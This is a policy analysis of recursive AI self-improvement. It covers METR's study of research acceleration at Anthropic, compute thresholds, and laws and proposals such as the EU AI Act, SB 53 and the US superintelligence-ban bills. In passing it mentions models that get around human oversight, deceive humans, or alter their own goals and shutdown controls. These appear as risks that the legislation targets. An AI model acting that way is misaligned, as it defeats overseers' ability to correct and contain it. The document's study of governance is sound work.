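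Hobbyists can contribute little to the frontier if improvements found on small models fail at large scale. And if small models gain little from improvements found on large ones, small training runs are getting better more slowly than the factors of 3 to 6 suggest. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains to many incremental changes that add up, and less to rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. This is mildly encouraging for small actors because they can adopt incremental changes one at a time, but they still don't know which changes will help on their budget.

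### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a company where AI does much of the research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees studied Anthropic from inside for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

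METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

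The data include models that Anthropic has not released, so people who see only its public products would have missed part of the acceleration. But the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also concedes that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like acceleration.

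METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than a doubling. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If labour rose twelvefold while compute stayed the same, the production function with a = 0.5 and s = 0.5 would give 1.8 times the output, close to what METR measured. This match would be good evidence for a compute bottleneck if the polls were reliable, but people are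 poor judges of their own productivity. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that even an earlier model was as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast.

A more modest gain would also fit. In a July note, a researcher at METR (2026) guessed that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research and development, because progress depends on compute as well as labour.

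Outsiders can't resolve this from the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which would help to determine s. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, small actors lack some of the know-how as well as the chips.

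METR also saw a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A regulator who relied on company reports could therefore react late, even to developments at frontier companies.

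### How much of the speed-up is compute?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But training compute does not include research compute, which is used to run experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait for it. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. This is the production function with s = 1 and a = 0.55.

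If labour and research compute both grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the logarithmic growth and compute 45%. AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to 44% (0.8 × 0.55). Tadepalli concludes that his result supports regulations that restrict research compute.

Tadepalli's argument rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, and we can't confirm from public evidence that the company did it. Chips are also scarce. A company that wants more of them for experiments must buy them or take them from training and paying customers, so Anthropic may well have added less compute than the formula recommends. METR, in a passage that thezvi quotes, saw no evidence that limits on experiment compute would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, and said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several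 times. The finding is still compatible with Tadepalli's argument, because a company with enough money can avoid a shortage by buying more chips.

For Anthropic, the dispute is partly about how to attribute progress. If the company bought chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, the result can be credited to both AI and compute. The distinction has practical consequences for a group that can't buy chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company that doubles both its effective labour and its research compute doubles its rate of progress. A group that gets the same doubling of labour from AI but no extra compute progresses only 1.46 times as fast as before. To double its pace without new chips, it would need its researchers to be 3.5 times as productive, the same figure as in the July METR note.

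### Catching up and overtaking

The evidence suggests that a small actor is likely to be able to reach last year's frontier cheaply, but unlikely to build something more capable than any existing system.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying the yearly gains from better hardware (1.5), growing investment (2.5) and better algorithms (3). A group with a constant budget still benefits from better hardware and, if the methods become public, from better algorithms. With both, its effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so it quickly approaches today's frontier level but falls further behind the frontier as it advances.

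Suppose a group can spend a thousandth of what a frontier company spends on training. If the cost of matching a given model falls 4.5-fold a year, the group needs about 4.6 years to match today's frontier model, or about 3.1 years if the cost falls 9-fold a year. If investment keeps growing at the same rate, the company's spending advantage will by then have grown from 1,000-fold to between 18,000- and 67,000-fold. Investment may well slow down, which would stop the gap from widening but would not close it.

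If ideas get harder to find (φ below 1), a group behind the leader can improve its algorithms faster because it has easier ideas left to find. With φ = 0.5, a group whose algorithms are a tenth as efficient as the leader's makes proportional gains about three times as fast for the same research effort. It can also read the leader's papers. Both advantages shrink as it approaches the frontier.

Training a model from scratch to match last year's frontier is still too expensive for most academic and independent developers. If a model cost $100 million to train last year, matching its capability would cost about $11 million to $22 million now. A well-funded company can pay that, but a university group usually can't, and a hobbyist certainly can't. University groups and hobbyists get recent capabilities by downloading weights or renting access, so they are limited by the models others have trained.

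A small group could still find an idea that transforms the field, but if it published the idea, frontier companies could apply it on far more chips. Keeping it secret would leave the group with only its own chips to exploit it. To overtake the frontier companies, the group would need an idea that outweighs an enormous difference in compute, or a way to learn from tiny experiments what others learn from huge ones. Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model treats the value of small experiments, x, as constant. If AI became much better than people at predicting large-scale results from small runs, x would rise, and a shortage of chips would matter less. Nothing in METR's public findings shows that this has happened, but it would do more than any other development to make overtaking possible for small groups.

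Improving a model can be dangerous even if it stays far behind the frontier. Genewein and colleagues write that, if current trends continue, a few dollars might pay for an AI run that finds nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Defenders with newer models would have an advantage, and they expect competition between attackers and defenders to keep demand for the best models high. But many people run old software and can't afford the newest model to protect it. A small actor could do them serious harm by slightly improving last year's model.

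## Whom would current laws and proposals cover?

No law in the European Union, California or New York forbids an AI system to improve itself. The frontier AI laws in these jurisdictions require developers of very large models to assess risks, publish information and report serious incidents. They cover almost no university groups, hobbyists or start-ups. Two proposals that progressive members of Congress announced in September 2026 go further and, depending on how courts interpret a few words, might cover a student who leaves an agent running over a weekend.

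### Laws already enacted

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for language models on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold if it judges them equally capable. The provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's recitals, a preamble that is not binding on its own, mention the risk that models might copy themselves or train other models, but no article creates a special duty for a model that does so.

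The act does not apply to models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. A university group that evolves a coding agent and writes a paper about it is therefore outside the act. A company that keeps a new model in-house and uses it only to help build the next one is arguably outside it too, and this is the use that worries people about recursive self-improvement.

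A smaller exemption applies to developers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence. They do not have to write the technical documentation otherwise required for regulators and downstream businesses, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not cover models classed as posing systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a model trained with that much compute is subject to the heavier duties even if its weights are published.

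California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 comes closest to regulating RSI by requiring this framework to address risks from the developers' internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

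SB 53 has no exemption for universities or open-weight models, but few of them would need one because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That much computation costs roughly $210 million, assuming $3 per chip-hour and H100s running at about 40% of their top speed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. The state then rewrote the act's definitions to follow California's. Whether the exemption survived makes little practical difference. Several American universities take in far more than $500 million a year, so a revenue test alone would not exclude them, but none of them is close to training a model with 10^26 operations.

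*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as attempts to govern frontier AI. Some of the federal bills would override all three if passed.

### A pause that covers fine-tuning

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) a day later. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one that took at least 10^25 operations to train. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Individuals who recklessly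 broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The words "modify" and "fine-tune" extend the bill to people who never train a large model. A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model may use very little computing power, but the bill counts what was used to train the original model. The start-up therefore has to stop if it builds on Llama 3.1 405B, but can continue if it builds on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the usual estimate.

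It is less clear whether the bill covers the university group. Rewriting a scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the bill regulates systems, and the scaffold is arguably part of the system. If so, the pause would forbid Ren and colleagues' experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations to train. It would allow the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose Qwen model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time and almost certainly took fewer operations than that to train. The two experiments are nearly the same, and the permitted one is harder to supervise because it runs on downloaded weights.

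The permanent ban could reach further than the pause. It covers superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own functions, and so does a personal assistant that writes itself new tools on a home computer. Most home projects would be exempt if the precursor ban applies only to systems above 10^25 operations, but if it applies to any system, a hobbyist running such an assistant on one graphics card would be breaking federal law.

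Casar surely doesn't intend the bill to cover hobbyists. He told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. But his intention would not bind a prosecutor, so the drafters should apply the precursor ban only above a set level of capability or compute, or at least exempt small-scale research.

### A ban on the conduct itself

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act addresses recursive self-improvement more directly than any other proposal. According to a summary that Khanna gave CNBC before publishing the bill, described in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the act would ban recursively self-improving models and any model that, on its own, alters its basic goals or the controls that contain it or shut it down. Such models would stay illegal until the government has safeguards in place and a new agency gives its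 approval. As of 29 September, Khanna planned to introduce the bill but had not yet done so.

According to the summary, the agency would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, license their training and deployment, and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. The summary gives no size limit for the ban on self-improving models. If the final text applies the ban only to the agency's licensees, it will cover a handful of companies. Otherwise, who it covers will depend on whether courts read "recursively self-improve" in the broad or the narrow sense.

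The criminal penalties are narrower, applying to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A hobbyist has no employer and probably no kill switch, but might still count as deploying an unauthorised system if the licensing rules had no lower limit.

### After the midterms

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is narrower than either ban and more likely to pass. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would require licensed outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would replace state laws on frontier AI.

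Democrats then won both chambers in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and it would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. It would not ban the practice, and the duty to report on it would presumably fall on the companies that the bill already covers.

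None of these bills is law. At the start of November, the two versions of the superintelligence ban were in committee, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day of the new Congress. President Trump could veto either. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before releasing new models, as The Standard notes. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A ban on self-improvement is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind, but a reporting duty seems more plausible.

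Lau and colleagues think that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the same election.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules that tie the pace of development to progress on safety.

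The speed limit would require a company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and narrow exceptions would probably allow the model to be used for safety and security work in the meantime. These details come from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from a conservative website that nonetheless sets out the plan point by point.

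Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure. Amodei replies that even a short delay keeps a new model from working on its successor immediately, and that the company may lengthen it. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

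The waiting period would not cover diffuse actors, because of both who it applies to and what it restricts. Parekh reads the legal framework as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, and Hot Air quotes Amodei's assurance that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". The restricted conduct is improving future frontier models, which a university group with a scaffold or a start-up with a fine-tuned copy is not doing. If a company sold access to its new model on the day it finished training, a university group could have that model rewrite a coding agent the same evening and publish the result. The rule would slow the company down, but the company could still adopt the group's method during its own waiting period, as long as it used an older model to do the work.

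The delay might be modest even for the companies. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one if the company releases better models every few months. These numbers depend on one speculative forecasting model, but the mechanism is convincing.

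The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes American regulation and defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), recent pacing proposals combine a compulsory lag like Amodei's with caps on the compute that companies may spend on capabilities research. Such caps would not constrain a group that has little compute.

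### Where Anthropic drew the line

Amodei's essay describes its target as frontier companies, but a bill needs a numerical threshold to define them. Anthropic had already circulated a draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. The technology investor David Sacks, whom Trump chose as his AI adviser in 2024, objected that the draft defines frontier models as those above 10^25 FLOP. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Hot Air makes the same complaint and puts the training of today's frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's threshold.

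Both are political opponents of Anthropic's proposals, but the arithmetic supports their argument. Under the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. If hardware keeps getting cheaper by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same run will cost less than $3 million in five years. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more companies every year, including some far behind the frontier. It would still not cover hobbyists or university groups that only edit scaffolds. A 10^25 threshold would burden start-ups that train their own models but miss most of the self-improvement research outside the large companies.

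The draft would also do little to restrict what it covers. Hashim points out that its evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would need a court's approval to block a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the draft's threshold for blocking as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim credits the draft with useful provisions on automated AI research but considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall.

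Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it. Amodei's November outline is stricter. The Greek trade outlet InfoCom reports in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that federal law would now be a minimum that states could build on, and that companies would stay liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

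OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's outline is more detailed and more explicit about limits than what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have offered. Casar replied on the evening Amodei's essay appeared that the country should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### A treaty with much lower limits

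The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would cover much smaller training runs. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and the use of more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

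Even these limits do not cover small projects. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A gaming card a sixth as fast as one H100 would need almost five years to reach 10^22. Liu and colleagues ran the Mendel Gödel Machine on eight H100s, half the number that triggers monitoring.

MIRI's draft covers those projects differently, by restricting research. Governments would have to prevent work that makes AI more capable or more efficient to train and use, regardless of how much compute the work needs. That could well include a better method for choosing which agent to evolve next, or an overnight autoresearch run that finds a faster training recipe. Of all the texts, the draft covers diffuse actors most completely, but this restriction is also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector can count chips but cannot easily tell what someone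 is thinking about or trying out on a laptop. The draft is a think tank's proposal, and it would bind only countries that signed it.

### Why it is hard to name the conduct

Legislators rely on compute because self-improvement is hard to define. Scientists from several countries who met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety declared in a 2024 consensus statement, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and assist. This is a sensible principle for frontier companies, but if it were a law for everyone, it would be unclear whether a student who starts an agent on Friday has approved every change it makes by Monday, and whether starting it counts as assistance.

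For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers about the problem in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. The 25 disagreed about whether regulators should set red lines, meaning limits that trigger a big response from developers or governments, and even the supporters saw difficulties.

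Such restrictions are hard to specify. A forecasting researcher told the interviewers that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a law forbidding any agent to raise its own benchmark score by more than 20 points would have stopped two coding agents, ELITE and the Darwin Gödel Machine. It would not cover a frontier company whose models each made the next one slightly easier to build, although that loop is far more dangerous.

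A vague definition can instead cover too much. One participant remarked that any AI includes some intelligence and "a compiler optimization". A compiler is a program that translates code into machine instructions, and programmers routinely use one to translate its own source code. If they improve the compiler, it can produce a faster version of itself. A law against software that improves itself could therefore be read to cover compilers, even though nobody wants to license them.

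The participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. They worried that a line drawn too early could stop harmless work, while one drawn too late would be useless. A former frontier company researcher nevertheless saw some merit in red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a description that also fits a compute threshold.

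Field and colleagues report that almost all of their 25 participants favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research, but only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. The team invited 182 people and found some of the participants through acquaintances, so the sample is not representative. The team also relied on one person to develop the categories for the answers. The study is therefore better evidence of which problems experts see than of how common those views are.

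Its participants also split by employer, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. A broader rule would therefore newly cover the people least convinced that it is needed.

Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid the definition by testing people instead of systems. An auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The student whose agent ran all weekend might well fail this test, but the proposal relies on independent auditors embedded in the large laboratories, so no auditor would test the student.

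The table shows how each law or proposal applies to the four cases. "University" means a group that evolves a scaffold, "start-up" means one that fine-tunes an open-weight model, and "foreign laboratory" means one that trains a very large model abroad and publishes its weights.

| Text and status | University | Hobbyist | Start-up | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | No, research exclusion | No | Usually no; only very heavy fine-tuning makes it a provider | Yes above 10^25 FLOP, if it offers the model in the EU |
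| California's SB 53, in force | No | No | Probably no, depending on how compute is counted | On paper above 10^26; hard to enforce |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Probably no | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315, enacted | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no | Perhaps |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in committee | Perhaps, if a scaffold change "modifies" a system above 10^25 | Perhaps, through the precursor ban | Yes, if the original model is above 10^25 | Only through its American business or an international agreement |
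| Human Control Over AI Act, announced | Perhaps, depending on the definition | Perhaps, depending on the definition | Perhaps, depending on the definition | Mostly through export controls and agreements |
| FRONTIER Act, under revision | Probably no | No | Probably no | Depends on its American business |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days, proposed | No | No | No | No, unless American law reaches it |
| Anthropic's 14 days, voluntary | No | No | No | No |
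| MIRI's treaty, draft | Yes, through research restrictions | In principle, through research restrictions | Yes; a ban above 10^23 FLOP of further training | Yes, if its country signs |

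## Can compute rules catch fine-tuning and inference?

Most frontier AI laws set their thresholds in training FLOP. Self-improving projects outside the large companies use compute mainly for fine-tuning, which adds very little to a model's training FLOP, and for inference, which usually adds none. A lower threshold would catch some fine-tuning, but no training threshold would catch an agent that only rewrites its scaffold.

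### How the count works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 FLOP. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token, and many large models leave most of their weights idle at any moment. Training also has to work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which takes about 4 FLOP more. This gives two rules of thumb:

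training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Suppose a start-up downloads a model with 50 billion active parameters and fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens. That takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Eight H100 chips, each running at about 40% of top speed (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second), would finish in 11 days but would need 99 years to reach the threshold. At $3 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $6,000.

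If a university group's agent only rewrites its scaffold, it adds no training FLOP, however long it runs. It also uses little inference compute. The Mendel Gödel Machine's run on Polyglot took about 320 chip-hours, or less than 5 × 10^20 FLOP at the same speed.

A good reason to leave inference out is that training changes what a model can do, while the total amount of inference mostly depends on how many people use it. The 50-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 FLOP of inference after 100 trillion tokens, whether it was writing recipes or rewriting its own code. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary approach, and finds that none of them covers inference.

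A recital of the EU's AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this even to data that the developer discards, unless the data is public. This matters for systems that train on the best of their own solutions. If the start-up's model generated ten tokens for every one kept, generating them would take 10^22 FLOP, about three times as much as the fine-tuning. The total would still be only 0.13% of the threshold.

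However, the guidelines leave out most research. Exploratory experiments do not count if they improve the model only through what people learn from them. Training a larger model does not count either if the developer uses its outputs to train a smaller one (distillation). The Commission presumably had human researchers in mind. If an agent runs a thousand small experiments and uses the results to pick its successor's training recipe, it is unclear whether those experiments count. For a rule about recursive self-improvement, this is a serious gap, because such experiments make up much of the feedback loop.

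### Who answers for a modified model

When a developer keeps training its own model, both the EU and California add the new computation to the old. The rules are harder to apply when someone modifies a model that another company trained.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the start-up's model was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold would then be 10^24 FLOP, and the start-up used 3 × 10^21, less than 1/300 of that. If the start-up could neither find out nor estimate the original training compute, a fixed threshold would apply under the guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, eleven times what the start-up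 used.

The Commission proposed a much stricter rule in its 2025 draft. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* puts the draft's threshold for modifications at around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, almost exactly the size of the start-up's job. A fixed threshold that low would have made many ordinary fine-tuners count as providers. The final test is relative because the same training data takes more computation on a bigger model, and the Commission did not want to penalise people for choosing one size over another.

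The relative test gives an odd result for the largest models. A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the act's threshold for systemic risk. But the test is only indicative. The Commission still assesses each case on its facts, and its guidelines do not bind the courts.

Self-improvement also happens in rounds. If the start-up's agent fine-tuned the model every week, it would pass the one-third threshold after about 330 rounds, provided that the compute from all the rounds is added together. It is unclear whether a regulator would treat the rounds as one modification or as hundreds.

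SB 53, by contrast, counts the computing used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the same interpretation. But the start-up would become a frontier developer only if its own computing passed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, which would take about 33,000 jobs of this size.

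If the start-up had fine-tuned a model already above 10^26, the result would arguably be a frontier model, but the start-up would still not be a frontier developer. The original company must report on the models it deploys itself, so on the plainest reading nobody would have to report on the start-up's version. California's legislature seems to have accepted gaps like this for now. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year.

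An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have reached further. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, though that threshold is 10,000 times the size of the start-up's job. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

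SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for smaller changes, because it required developers to guard against harm from modified versions of their models too. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's broad definition of a modification included giving a model access to tools and combining it with other software, and a scaffold does both. The bill would therefore have covered scaffold changes, but the duty would have fallen on the company that trained the model, not on the student who wrote the scaffold. It would also have applied only to models above its high threshold, so it would not have covered the start-up's model or any agent built on it.

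### What thresholds miss

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveys criticism of compute thresholds in two feasibility studies. The earlier one, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), cites Pistillo and Villalobos's finding that developers can reuse the capabilities of existing models through fine-tuning, distillation or enlarging a smaller model. In all three cases, most of the computation has already been done, so a rule that counts only the latest run omits it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and it is so widespread that Pistillo and Villalobos think regulators could not practically track it.

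The remaining weakness is inference scaling, or using more computation on each answer, such as by having the model reason for longer or make many attempts. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that uses more computation at inference. He concludes that the idea that training compute determines capability is now "empirically false at the frontier".

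Training still matters because it is a one-time expense, while extra inference adds to the cost of every question. A group with eight chips could afford the extra inference for one valuable problem, but probably not for the thousands of attempts that a self-improvement run needs. Inference scaling therefore weakens compute thresholds most for people who already have plenty of chips.

Every fixed compute threshold weakens as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a capability that now takes 10^25 FLOP to train will take about 4 × 10^23 in three years. Ansari quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

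Critics disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise it to 10^26 FLOP because frontier training runs have grown so much. Others point to capable open-weight models that took far less computation than their predecessors, which suggests that the threshold is already too high. Both criticisms can be right, because the first is about which companies are at the frontier and the second is about which models are dangerous, and a single threshold cannot identify both.

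### Filters, lower lines and capability tests

Defenders of thresholds mostly answer that a threshold is only a first filter. Developers have to plan large training runs and reserve chips for them, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. The EU requires a developer to notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training ends. Capability tests can't give such early warning because they need a finished model. The filter can also be wrong without doing much harm, since a developer may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute would indicate, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Ansari accepts this defence and calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

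The defence works well for frontier companies but does little for diffuse actors, because the filter excludes them at the first step and no later step covers them.

Regulators could instead lower the threshold. They would need a threshold of about 10^21 FLOP to catch the start-up's job, and a single H100 passes that in 29 days. Catching a night of Karpathy's autoresearch, with its hundred five-minute training runs, would require a threshold of about 10^19, which would also cover a lot of student coursework. Ansari cites Puri's warning that lowering thresholds far enough to stop attacks with very small AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

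Capability triggers are better than compute rules in principle, because they apply however a system gained its abilities. One proposal that Ansari describes would classify models by their performance in four cognitive domains. But a small developer would not know whether the law covered it until someone had tested its model. Self-modifying agents are even harder to assess, because a regulator would have to test the model and scaffold together, then test them again after each significant change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates about 55 different agents in a single short run.

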